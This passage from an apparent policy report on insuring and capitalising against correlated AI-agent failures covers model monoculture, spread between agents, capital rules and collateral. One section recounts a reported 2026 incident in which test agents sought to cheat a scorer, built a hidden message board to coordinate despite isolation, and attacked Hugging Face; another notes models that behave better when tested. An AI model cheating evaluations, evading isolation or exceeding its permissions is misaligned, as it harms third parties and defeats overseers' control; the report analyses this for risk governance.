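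Spreading the agents over several models would help if the models' shocks were independent. With the same numbers, the harm in the worst periods falls from 0.75 to about 0.66 with half the agents on each of two models, and to about 0.50 with three models. Three is realistic because three developers' models underlie over 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The actual protection depends on whether different developers' models fail independently.

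### Whether different models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with more possible answers per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

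Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a firm called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. If this pattern holds, models may become less independent as they improve.

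The same researchers simulated companies that use AI to screen job applicants. Each company interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 companies chose independently at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because the companies were filling the same job and weak applicants should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom the models misjudge would also have few other chances.

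Later studies suggest that using one model to check another gives less protection than it appears to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

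Software shows the same tendency. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents running 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program, and many versions failed on the same inputs. A company that uses similar models to write, defend and test its software may therefore miss the same flaw in all three tasks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting developers or model families can overstate how independent a group of models is.

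Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on the outputs of a common teacher. The average number of distinct attacks needed to defeat all eight then fell from 5.4 to 4.1.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the evidence from exam questions. Two students who never met will both fail the hardest questions, but that doesn't show they share a flaw. When the researchers adjusted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

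But Jo and colleagues also found a reason to distrust that reassuring result. Statisticians have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the statistics won't show the shared flaw. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated, and a correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. For the leaderboard as a whole, they could not tell whether models failed together because the questions were hard or because the models shared a blind spot.

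For an insurer, the timing of the failures matters more than this dispute. If every model gives bad advice about the same obscure tax rule, but customers ask about it on different days over many years, the claims will arrive at a steady rate. They become a catastrophe only if something such as a new law, a market panic or an attack puts the same hard case to thousands of deployments at once. The claims would then arrive together whether the models shared a flaw or the question was hard for everyone. Exam results show that models tend to make the same mistakes, but they don't measure how often those mistakes would happen at the same time.

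*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closer to testing this by simulating financial markets in which AI agents trade. When the agents faced hostile information, their failures coincided, and the resulting tracking error was five to seven times what random noise alone produced. Using models from more developers did not remove the main cause. A simulation leaves out much of what steadies or upsets a real market, and the experiments did not test whether the effect persists with more agents.

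### Failures that spread between agents

Agents can also fail together because one failure causes others, even if they started out independent. Nagaraj and Lee borrow the mathematics of epidemics to show how. Let β be the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises in turn. If β is below 1, an outbreak soon dies out. If it is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share *S* of a large fleet, where

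***S* = 1 − e<sup>−β*S*</sup>**

The outbreak can reach 31 per cent of the fleet at a β of 1.2 and 80 per cent at a β of 2, so a small reduction in contact can make a large difference near the threshold. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to 20 per cent of the fleet, but an attacker who started one in every group would still reach 80 per cent.

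A compromised agent can also spread a failure by messaging other agents and persuading them to misuse their legitimate permissions. Suppose each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through shared passwords and tools, and 0.4 more through persuasion. The total of 1.2 is above 1, so the failure can keep spreading. An inspector who checked only the passwords and tools would find 0.8 and call the fleet safe.

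Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that imitate each other. If each agent adds half of the others' average harm to its own, the harm from a common shock doubles. Even agents that share no model could have correlated losses if they followed each other more closely in a crisis, but nobody has tested whether they do. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment in which AI agents followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for financial professionals. In calm conditions, then, agents may be less prone to herding than people.

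The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began after agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, in a test of their hacking skills. A fault in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed each other's activity in a shared store of software packages. One of them set up a message board there, and within days about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

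This does not mean that 700 out of 1,200 independent deployments would fail, because the agents on the board had found each other partly by already looking for ways to cheat, and they then divided up the work. As a share of all the agents launched, the figure was much smaller (3.5 per cent if there were 20,000, for example). METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read much of the evidence.

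The incident still shows two ways correlation can arise. A single fault in the test gave many agents the same reason to misbehave, and a shared package store let them act together. The incident also weakens the assumption that harm grows in proportion to the number of agents. By sharing results, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so 1,000 agents with a shared message board may be more dangerous than 1,000 isolated ones. If a regulator measured exposure in agent hours or steps, it would need to give a higher risk weight to agents that can communicate.

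### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Ordinary software has already produced both kinds of correlated loss. In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread from machine to machine through company networks around the world and disrupted firms such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. They crashed because each had received the same update, and the fault did not spread between them.

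| Event | How the failure reached its victims | Estimated loss | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Spread between computers | About $10 billion | About $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | One update sent to all | $5.4 billion, for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft | $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion |

The estimates don't cover the same victims. The $10 billion estimate is from the White House, and the $3 billion one is from Property Claim Services, which tallies insurers' losses. Parametrix, which models technology outages for insurers, produced both CrowdStrike figures, and its total leaves out smaller companies and public bodies.

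In both cases insurers paid only a minority of the cost. Many cyber policies cover an outage only after it has lasted several hours, and then up to a limit. These terms protected insurers from much of the CrowdStrike loss, and they absorbed the rest without difficulty. So a shared failure can hit thousands of companies at once and still be insurable. But the companies bore most of the damage, and a charge on developers meant to compensate victims would have to cover that part too.

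NotPetya caused insurers more trouble because much of the insured loss fell under policies not written with cyberattacks in mind. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of "silent cyber" to this episode. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, responded by requiring property insurers to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses. Insurers are now exposed to losses from AI agents in much the same way, through ordinary policies that were not written with such agents in mind.

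The CrowdStrike outage also suggests the cheap remedy of releasing an update to a few customers first, which CrowdStrike began doing afterwards. In Nagaraj and Lee's calculation for irreversible harm, exposing a tenth of the fleet to a common shock instead of all of it reduces the average harm in the worst periods from about 0.30 to 0.04. A deployer can stage its own updates, but only the developer can stage an update to a model that it runs for everyone. This is one reason to charge the developer, rather than its customers, for shared failures.

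### Which tests of insurability a shared model fails

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, recording whether each product covered the threat, excluded it or left it unclear. Three people independently coded each combination and discussed their disagreements. The comparison relies largely on insurers' public statements, so it shows what they claim to cover rather than what they would pay.

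Leung and colleagues found that insurers treated AI as several separate risks. Some offered cover for models whose performance declines over time, others for false statements by chatbots, and others for copyright claims or fraud using faked voices and video. The study identified only one "genuinely novel" limit to insurability, the failure of a model that many policyholders depend on.

One list gives six conditions that make a risk insurable. Losses should be accidental and independent of each other, and insurers should be able to estimate their probability and size. The largest possible loss should be limited. The premium has to suit both the insurer and the policyholder, and the cover should not encourage policyholders to cause losses deliberately or take less care.

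The failure of a shared model violates the independence condition. The probability and size of the losses are also hard to estimate, because no large failure of this kind has yet produced claims to learn from. An insurer can cap the loss on each policy, but the total may still be enormous if all the policies pay at once. The other two conditions are less of a problem, because a bad update is accidental from the customer's point of view and the customer gains nothing by causing it.

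The remaining condition, an acceptable premium, follows from the others. Suppose the insurer in the first example sells 10,000 policies that each pay $1 million after a failure, and wants to be able to pay every claim even in a year so bad that it is expected only once in 1,000 years. Its investors supply the money needed beyond average claims and want a 10 per cent annual return on it.

| Latent correlation | Average yearly claims | Claims in a once-in-1,000-years year | Premium per policy |
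|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $130 million | $10,300 |
| 0.2 | $100 million | $1.46 billion | $23,600 |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $4.2 billion | $51,000 |

Customers whose losses average $10,000 a year might pay $23,600 to avoid a ruinous claim, but fewer would pay $51,000. An insurer that doesn't know which row applies will tend to charge as if a bad one does, or refuse to sell.

This table exaggerates the problem for a large insurer, which also covers fires, ships and earthquakes. Those losses have little to do with AI, so the same money can back all of them. A correlated AI loss is therefore insurable if it is small compared with the insurer's other risks. Insurers already sell earthquake cover on this basis, even though one earthquake damages thousands of houses. It becomes difficult when so much of the economy depends on a few models that the AI loss would exceed the rest of the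 business.

### How insurers are excluding AI

Three large American insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business liability policies. According to aicentral, WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely contain it. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately.

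In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published two optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury and for advertising and personal injury claims, such as defamation. The other, CG 40 48, removes only the advertising and personal injury cover. If a business's chatbot defamed someone, its renewed policy might therefore no longer cover the claim.

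These exclusions are poorly matched to the problem of correlation. A chatbot that invents a lawsuit against one company produces a single, limited claim, which insurers handle well. Insurers also say they are concerned that AI is a broad technology likely to produce more claims over time. That is a reason to exclude it entirely, but it has little to do with shared failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which favours explicit cover for agents, recommends a narrower exclusion for now, for losses caused by the failure of the company that supplies the model. The paper's lead author works for a firm that sells AI insurance and stands to gain if such cover spreads, although its other authors include researchers, brokers and staff at AI developers.

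The paper also suggests that contracts should specify what makes separate claims count as one event. Suppose a faulty model update leads to 1,000 claims of $1 million each, and the policies covering them share a limit of $100 million per event. The insurers pay $100 million if the claims count as one event, and $1 billion if each claim is a separate event. Without clear wording, a court would have to choose between these figures after the loss.

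Specialist cover is appearing at the same time. In March 2026 HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses. QBE has introduced cover for fines under the European Union's AI Act, provided the customer can show it followed the act's governance rules. These products mostly cover separate accidents at individual companies, the kind of risk that insurers can pool.

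If insurers exclude the shared failure from coverage, deployers have to bear the loss or recover it from the developer. A single deployer that lost $1 million could probably recover it. But claims from ten thousand deployers with $10 billion in total losses might bankrupt the developer, and most of them would then recover little. The exclusion therefore shifts liability for the largest losses back to the developer, the party most likely to be unable to pay them.

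Insurers could also make a disaster worse by reacting to it together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that, in the worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. The loss of terrorism insurance held up construction and air travel in a similar way after the attacks of 11 September 2001. For losses on this scale, the paper recommends arrangements such as an industry mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

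### Why correlation may be only partial

The common-shock calculation assumes that a fault affects every deployment, but deployments of the same model can differ greatly. One company may use the model to draft letters that a person reads before sending, while another lets it move money. A fault in handling bank details would harm only the second company. Companies also set different permissions and may stay on an older version for months after an update. An attacker may be able to reach a public chatbot but not an agent that reads only internal documents.

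Several findings above suggest that correlated failures can be partial. Most of the agents in OpenAI's test never joined the attack on Hugging Face. The eight models that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues studied took about four distinct attacks to defeat, even after their common training. The CrowdStrike update reached less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers.

Even weakly correlated failures can cause large losses. Suppose a shared fault has a one in 500 chance of occurring each year, and safeguards stop it in 70 per cent of deployments. If the average failure rate is still 1 per cent, the correlation between failures is only about 0.017, which would be hard to detect in a few years of claims. But in a year when the fault occurs, 3,000 of the 10,000 deployments fail instead of the usual 100 or so. If safeguards stopped the fault in 95 per cent of deployments, 500 would fail,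 and an insurer could probably cope.

Safeguards also help less if they fail together. Many deployers rely on filters that the developer supplies, so one attack may get past all of them. Having a person approve large transfers protects a company less on a day when every agent behaves strangely and the reviewers can't keep up. Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with an agent whose safeguards can normally contain 1.5 units of harm, while its active permissions could cause only 0.3, which leaves a margin of 1.2. Under stress, dormant permissions come into use and the possible harm rises to 2.2, while the overloaded safeguards can contain only 0.6, which leaves a shortfall of 1.6.

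Claims data alone would not show which of these accounts is right. As Nagaraj and Lee point out, a hidden fault in a shared model, a failure that spreads, and agents that imitate each other can all produce the same rise in total losses. Each needs a different remedy. Staged updates limit a shared fault and isolation limits spread, but neither helps with imitation if every group of agents faces the same crisis.

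A regulator could learn more by asking deployers which model and version they use, what their agents can access and which safeguards come from the developer. It could then choose a specific event, such as a bad update to one model, and estimate how many deployments would fail and how much damage the failures would cause. This would not give the probability of the event, but it would let the regulator count the deployments at risk instead of relying on a correlation that nobody can yet measure.

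## Holding capital against losses

An insurer or fund that knew exactly how much it could lose in its worst year would still need the money to cover that loss when it came. Bank regulators deal with this by requiring each bank to raise part of its funding from its owners, who take losses first.

### What bank capital does

Suppose a bank has made €100 million of loans. It borrowed €92 million of that from depositors and other lenders, and its shareholders put in the other €8 million, which is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders' stake shrinks to €3 million and the depositors lose nothing. If the losses reach €10 million, the shareholders lose everything and the bank is €2 million short of what it owes.

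Interest covers the expected losses, so capital is held to cover larger ones. Capital also gives the owners a reason to avoid them, because their own money is lost first.

A capital requirement restricts where a bank gets its money, not what it does with it. The bank in the example has lent out the €8 million along with the rest of its money. News reports and official documents often describe capital as money that banks set aside, which the economist Admati (2015) calls "patently false". Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion* explains that cash reserves are something a bank owns, like its loans, and compares shareholders' capital with the money a homeowner has put into her house, which isn't sitting idle either. Much of the confusion comes from the word "hold", and *The Parade of the Bankers* (2024) puts the claim that banks hold capital first in its list of flawed claims about banking.

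An AI developer's capital would likewise be tied up in its business. If a developer has $60 billion of data centres and borrowed $40 billion to build them, its capital is $20 billion, all of it in buildings and chips. It could pay victims $15 billion, but only by selling data centres or borrowing more against them. A disaster that made customers abandon its models might also make the data centres worth less.

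Banks and AI developers also differ in who suffers the loss. A bad loan automatically reduces the bank's capital because the loan is the bank's own asset. Harm from an AI model mostly falls on outsiders, and it reduces the developer's capital only if the law makes the developer pay. Without liability, a capital requirement would protect the developer's lenders but would not help a victim such as Wolf River.

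### The cost of a large buffer

Suppose a developer's model runs in a very large number of deployments, with $100 billion at stake in total. Each deployment has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and a failure loses everything at stake in that deployment. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. With a latent correlation of 0.2, Vasicek's formula gives a 1-in-1,000-year loss of about $14.6 billion. If the developer covers the expected $1 billion through its prices, it needs capital for the other $13.6 billion.

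If owners' money costs 10 percentage points a year more than borrowing, that capital costs the developer about $1.4 billion a year, which is more than the expected loss itself. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the correlation matters even more:

| Chance of failure | Latent correlation | Expected loss | Once-in-1,000-years loss | Capital needed | Extra yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
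| 1% | 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | None | None |
| 1% | 0.2 | $1 billion | $14.6 billion | $13.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 1% | 0.5 | $1 billion | $42 billion | $41 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | $0.5 billion | $9.1 billion | $8.6 billion | $0.9 billion |

The last row shows the effect of a precaution that halves the chance of failure. The developer saves about $500 million a year because it needs less capital. A charge equal to the expected loss would also fall by $500 million, but the match is a coincidence. If owners' money cost only two percentage points more than borrowing, the precaution would save the developer $100 million in capital costs.

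*The Parade of the Bankers* also lists "Equity funding is expensive" as a flawed claim. Equity is the owners' money. Suppose a bank with €100 million of assets earns 5 per cent on them and borrows at 4 per cent. With €10 million of capital, its owners make €1.4 million a year, a return of 14 per cent. With €30 million of capital, they make €2.2 million, or about 7 per cent. Their return is lower partly because they take less risk. If the assets lose 2 per cent of their value, owners with €30 million of capital lose about 7 per cent of their stake, while owners with €10 million lose 20 per cent.

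Government policy accounts for some of the remaining cost. Admati (2024) argues that taxes and other subsidies favour debt, and that banks funded by debt can pass some of their costs and risks on to others. When a bank has to replace debt with capital, its shareholders lose part of this subsidy and the public stops paying for that part. Some of the developer's $1.4 billion would likewise be a cost to its shareholders but not to society. Developers have no insured deposits, so their subsidy is probably smaller than the banks'.

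If Admati is right, a capital requirement is a cheap way to protect victims, but its yearly cost is too small to give a developer much reason to take precautions. The requirement would then have to deter carelessness mainly by giving the owners more to lose. A developer that already raises most of its money by selling shares might meet the requirement without changing anything.

### What capital requirements did to banks

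A bank with more capital can absorb larger losses before it fails. If a bank's assets lose 10 per cent of their value, it survives with capital equal to 15 per cent of its assets and fails with capital equal to 5 per cent. It is less clear whether a higher requirement also makes a bank choose safer loans.

Mariathasan and Merrouche found that unweighted capital ratios helped to predict bank failures when the risk of a crisis was high. This is only indirect evidence that forcing a reckless bank to raise capital would make it cautious, because cautious managers may choose to hold more capital anyway.

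The evidence on lending comes from a German reform, studied by Behn and colleagues, that lowered capital requirements. Lending by banks that used their own models rose by about 9 per cent relative to lending by other banks. If the effect also works in reverse, higher requirements would reduce lending. The estimate is a rough guide, because few banks chose to use their own models, and those that did were not typical.

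Losing some of that lending might have been no great cost, since it was in their new loans that the banks understated risk most.

A developer short of capital could sell new shares, keep more of its profits, borrow less for data centres or withdraw the products with the highest risk weights. Only withdrawing products directly reduces the danger to outsiders, but users then lose products they find useful. The bank evidence does not show which option a developer would choose.

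### A reserve taken from token revenue

In 2026 Chatwell, a former trader who now researches explainable AI, proposed the risk-weighted token reserve, a capital rule for leading AI developers. He compares these developers to banks' trading desks before the 2008 crisis, when risk managers had too little power to restrain the traders. Developers pay their alignment researchers, who work on whether a model does what people intend, partly in company shares. Chatwell thinks this weakens the researchers' incentive to object.

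The share of token revenue that a developer must hold back depends on which of three tiers its models fall into. The last column applies his percentages to a developer with $20 billion of token revenue:

| Tier | Type of model | Share of token revenue | Reserve on $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialised, with formal proofs covering more than 80% of its outputs | 1–3% | $200–600 million |
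| 2 | General-purpose and at the frontier, with outside testing and some formal proofs | 5–10% | $1–2 billion |
| 3 | Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $4–7 billion or more |

A developer that moved all its revenue from tier 3 to tier 2 would free at least $2 billion of capital, giving it a strong incentive to make its models easier to verify.

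Chatwell presents the percentages in the table as illustrations and does not derive them from losses. They could mean either a constant reserve or a yearly contribution. A bank regulator would start with the chance of failure, the size of the loss and the correlation, as in the $13.6 billion example. If the developer in that example had $20 billion of token revenue, a constant reserve of 20 per cent would be $4 billion, just over a quarter of the once-in-1,000-years loss. If it added 20 per cent of its revenue every year, the reserve would exceed the whole loss in the fourth year and keep growing.

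He also expects the reserve for a risky model to grow faster than its token revenue as the model becomes more capable. With a fixed percentage, the reserve and the revenue grow at the same rate, so the reserve would outpace revenue only if the developer moved into a higher tier or the regulator raised the percentages.

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but a program written to shut down a power grid may meet its specification too. Chatwell accepts that proofs alone do not establish alignment, and would add behavioural tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The regulator would then have to deal with models that recognise tests and behave better in them.

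The most important missing detail is what event would release the money. Losses reduce bank capital directly, but a separate reserve needs a rule about who can claim, for what kind of harm, and who decides. If victims needed a court judgment, they might wait for years. If the reserve paid out only when the developer went bankrupt, its other creditors might claim the money too, unless the law put victims first. The rule also has to specify whether the developer gets the money back when it retires a model, because a reserve that is never returned is effectively a levy.

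Chatwell describes the reserve as a source of liquidity, so it resembles cash more than bank capital. Cash would be better for victims, because a developer could pay them without selling a data centre. Holding cash would also cost the developer more, because the developer could not invest that money in its business.

One reader objected that banks need capital because they expose the economy to financial risk, while the worst dangers of AI are to people's lives. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that the financial cost is tangible and that policymakers can control it. He called it "probably the only stick they have to hand". This understates their options, since governments can also license dangerous systems or ban them.

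Chatwell also suggests that regulators could make the companies that use AI bear the cost of misaligned models. Developers would then have to compete on alignment as well as on intelligence and price. This might work for harms that a company can trace to its own use of a model. But like a reserve based on token revenue, it would miss harm that occurs during a developer's internal tests.

### Why agents may have no counterpart to capital

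Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital, unlike the bank formula for expected loss, has no equivalent for AI agents. They give three reasons.

Harms from AI agents have no common unit. A bank can add up its possible loan losses and compare the total with its capital, because a euro of capital offsets a euro of loss on any loan. But in a single session, an agent might leak passwords, send money to the wrong account and break a compliance rule, and there is no accepted way to combine these harms into one total.

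Protections against harm by AI agents do not add up, or substitute for each other, the way euros of capital do. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of an agent's harmful actions. A second reviewer, equally good and working independently, would catch 60 per cent of the rest, so together they would catch 84 per cent. More reviewers cannot restore a deleted database, and a backup cannot stop a leak. A switch that shuts the agent down helps only if somebody uses it in time.

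Nagaraj and Lee emphasize irreversible harm most. Capital makes sense for a financial loss because money paid later can compensate for it, but no reserve can make stolen data secret again. Their example is an agent whose average loss in the worst 1 per cent of episodes must stay below $2,500. About 0.59 per cent of episodes end in a catastrophe costing at least $50,000, so catastrophes make up about 59 per cent of the worst episodes, and the average loss in those episodes is at least $29,700. Spending more on detection and repair cannot bring that average below $2,500, so the deployer has to prevent the catastrophes.

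The figures are invented, and the conclusion assumes that reviewers can't stop an irreversible action before it happens. In the payment agent example they can, because a person approves each large transfer before the money leaves. Nagaraj and Lee count a separate approval process outside the agent's control as a form of prevention. That is consistent with their result, but it means the result rules out only review that comes too late to stop the action.

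### What capital can still do

Money can compensate for many harms that nobody can undo. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of an irrevocable payment. If an agent sends $5 million of a company's money to a stranger, the company may never recover that payment, but another $5 million would make up for the loss. A fire is irreversible too, and people insure their houses against it. Money compensates only partly for leaked medical records, and it cannot compensate people who have died.

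The lack of a common unit is also less of a problem for a fund that pays legal claims, because courts already put dollar figures on injuries and damaged reputations, however roughly. A regulator setting a capital requirement would have to predict those awards, which is hard, but it wouldn't need its own method of converting harms into dollars. And although reviewers and backups can't replace each other, the same capital can pay for either kind of failure. Capital can't replace prevention, for the three reasons given, but it may still be useful to a developer.

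Capital can deter harm even when it is too small to cover all the losses. The developer in the second section refused the $300 million precaution because it had only $20 billion to lose. It would take the precaution if the law required it to have more than $60 billion of its owners' money at risk. The $100 billion disaster would then be half as likely, though if it still happened, up to $40 billion of the victims' losses would go uncompensated.

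Requiring capital could be an expensive way to get a precaution. If capital costs the developer an extra 10 per cent a year, another $40 billion of it would cost $4 billion annually, while the precaution prevents only $500 million of expected harm. A charge equal to the expected harm would lead to the same precaution without tying up any capital. The case for requiring capital is stronger if it costs society much less than 10 per cent, as Admati's argument implies, or if the government mainly wants victims to be paid.

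No plausible capital requirement would cover a catastrophe that caused trillions of dollars in losses. Nagaraj and Lee's case for prevention is much stronger for harm on that scale.

### Collateral for a single task

A regulator or marketplace could also require money for each task instead of one large buffer for the whole company. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that works this way. In its example, a user asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars, and a third party holds the $2 fee until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job.

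Because the agent needs the $10 before anybody can check its work, the user can also buy protection for that money. An underwriter charges the user a 20-cent premium and asks the business that runs the agent to put up $1 as collateral. If the agent loses the $10 in a way the policy covers, the business forfeits its $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9. Otherwise the business gets its $1 back. If the business refuses to put up collateral, the user can cancel or go ahead without protection.

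Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs, with an average failure chance of 15 per cent. The underwriter set its terms with two formulas:

**collateral share = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*p* − *m*)</sup>)**

**premium = *p* × (1 − collateral share) × amount × (1 + λ)**

*p* is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, *m* is the value of *p* at which the underwriter requires collateral for half the amount, and *s* sets how sharply the requirement rises around *m*. The margin λ covers the underwriter's costs and profit. For a $1,000 job with a *p* of 15 per cent, an *m* of 20 per cent and an *s* of 10, the business must post $378 in collateral. That leaves $622 at risk, and with a λ of 0.2 the user pays a premium of $112.

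When the underwriter knew every job's true risk and charged no margin, users bought cover for 45 per cent of jobs. Their losses fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. With a margin of 10 per cent, it ended with $3,419. With a margin of 100 per cent, users bought cover for only 13 per cent of jobs, and their losses fell by 24 per cent. An underwriter that overlooked every risk charged nothing for cover. Users took it for 82 per cent of jobs, and the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt. High demand for cover can therefore be a sign that it is underpriced.

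Across the different margins, the number of failures fell by 12 to 23 per cent because fewer risky jobs went ahead. Businesses were less willing to put up larger amounts of collateral, and when they refused, users cancelled half the time. The simulation could not have shown that collateral makes agents safer, because collateral did not affect any job's chance of failure.

The reduction in users' losses leaves out the premiums they paid, so it overstates how much better off they were. The simulation also had no correlated failures, which could cost the underwriter far more than independent ones. Hua and colleagues did not try to match real failure rates, so the simulation is useful mainly for showing how the parts of their system interact.

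Collateral of this kind protects the user who hired the agent but not an outsider whom the agent harms. The business that runs the agent posts the collateral, and it may not have trained the model. The model's developer would have a financial reason to make the model safer only if underwriters required less collateral for safer models and businesses switched to those models. In principle, a regulator could extend collateral to outsiders' claims, but many of those claims would be made long after the collateral had been returned.

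### Safety controls in place of money

Nagaraj and Lee would replace the bank's capital calculation with a search for the cheapest combination of safety controls that keeps harm within set limits under a range of attacks. In their example, prevention costs four times as much per unit as review. The cheapest plan still uses prevention to remove about 99 per cent of catastrophic harm, because review and repair cannot reduce that harm.

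A more practical version comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, who proposes it for models that developers use inside their own companies. A riskier model would need more testing, more independent audits and tighter limits on what it can do. Mehta measures the possible damage with this formula:

**compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. In Mehta's invented example, a developer trains a research agent with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Evaluators give it 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, and multiplying the operations by both scores gives a compute at risk of about 3.2 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has not fully disclosed which tools the agent can use, the true scores could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. Mehta uses these higher scores,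 which double the compute at risk to about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the strictest tier. This would give developers a reason to disclose more.

A second measure counts the hours that testers have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for less if the testers work for the developer or have little access to the model:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
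|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The agent has had fewer than the 1,000 weighted hours of testing that the strictest tier requires. It also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the required 0.75. Until an independent audit is complete, the developer must therefore restrict the agent's network access, stop it from changing software that other systems use, and not give it more users or tools.

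Restrictions like these are better suited than money to irreversible harm because they take effect before anything goes wrong. The developer also loses time and useful work, which gives it a reason to make the agent safer. But the restrictions provide nothing for victims if the controls fail. The measure of testing also rewards effort rather than results, since a thousand hours count the same whether testers find ten serious flaws or none. Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model is not always safer.

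Mehta also acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but no equivalent exists for an AI model's capabilities. Investors and lenders continually reassess a bank's risk, while nobody does this for a developer's internal models. AI capabilities also change within weeks or months, which leaves supervisors little time to react. A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but no institution could do anything similar after a dangerous model had spread. Mehta says his ratios and tiers could give false assurance, so pilot exercises should test them before anyone relies on them.

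Scoring models against the rest of the industry also means that a model can leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer. If another developer built a system twice as autonomous as any before it, a proportional scale would halve the research agent's autonomy score. The agent's compute at risk would then fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵ even on the cautious estimate, which would take it out of the strictest tier. Mehta sees an advantage in letting the scale move with the industry, but a fixed scale would keep the controls in place for as long as the danger remained.

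## Premiums, levies and shared industry funds

Unlike capital, which a developer keeps, premiums and levies go to an insurer, an industry fund or the government, which then decides how to use the money. American banks have paid for deposit insurance this way since the 1930s.

### Deposit insurance at a flat price

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, collects premiums from banks and uses the money to repay insured depositors when a bank fails. Garnett, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*, explain that for nearly sixty years the law required banks to pay the same rate, at first about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits.

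Suppose two banks each have $1 billion of deposits. One lends cautiously and costs the fund $200,000 a year on average, while the other backs speculative property deals and costs it $1.46 million. At 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, both pay $830,000, so the cautious bank overpays by $630,000 and the reckless one underpays by the same amount.

If the cautious bank copied its rival, it would add $1.26 million a year to the fund's expected losses without paying any more. Its depositors would have little reason to object, because the fund protects them whatever the bank does with their money. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss.

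Bank failures rose in the 1980s and drained the FDIC's insurance fund. The failures had causes other than the flat premium rate, so they don't show how much of the risk-taking came from that rate. Congress responded to them in 1991 by ordering the FDIC to base premiums on risk.

### Risk-based rates and the years without premiums

From 1993 the FDIC sorted banks by their capital and by the ratings that government examiners gave them. The table shows the yearly premium in cents for each $100 of deposits:

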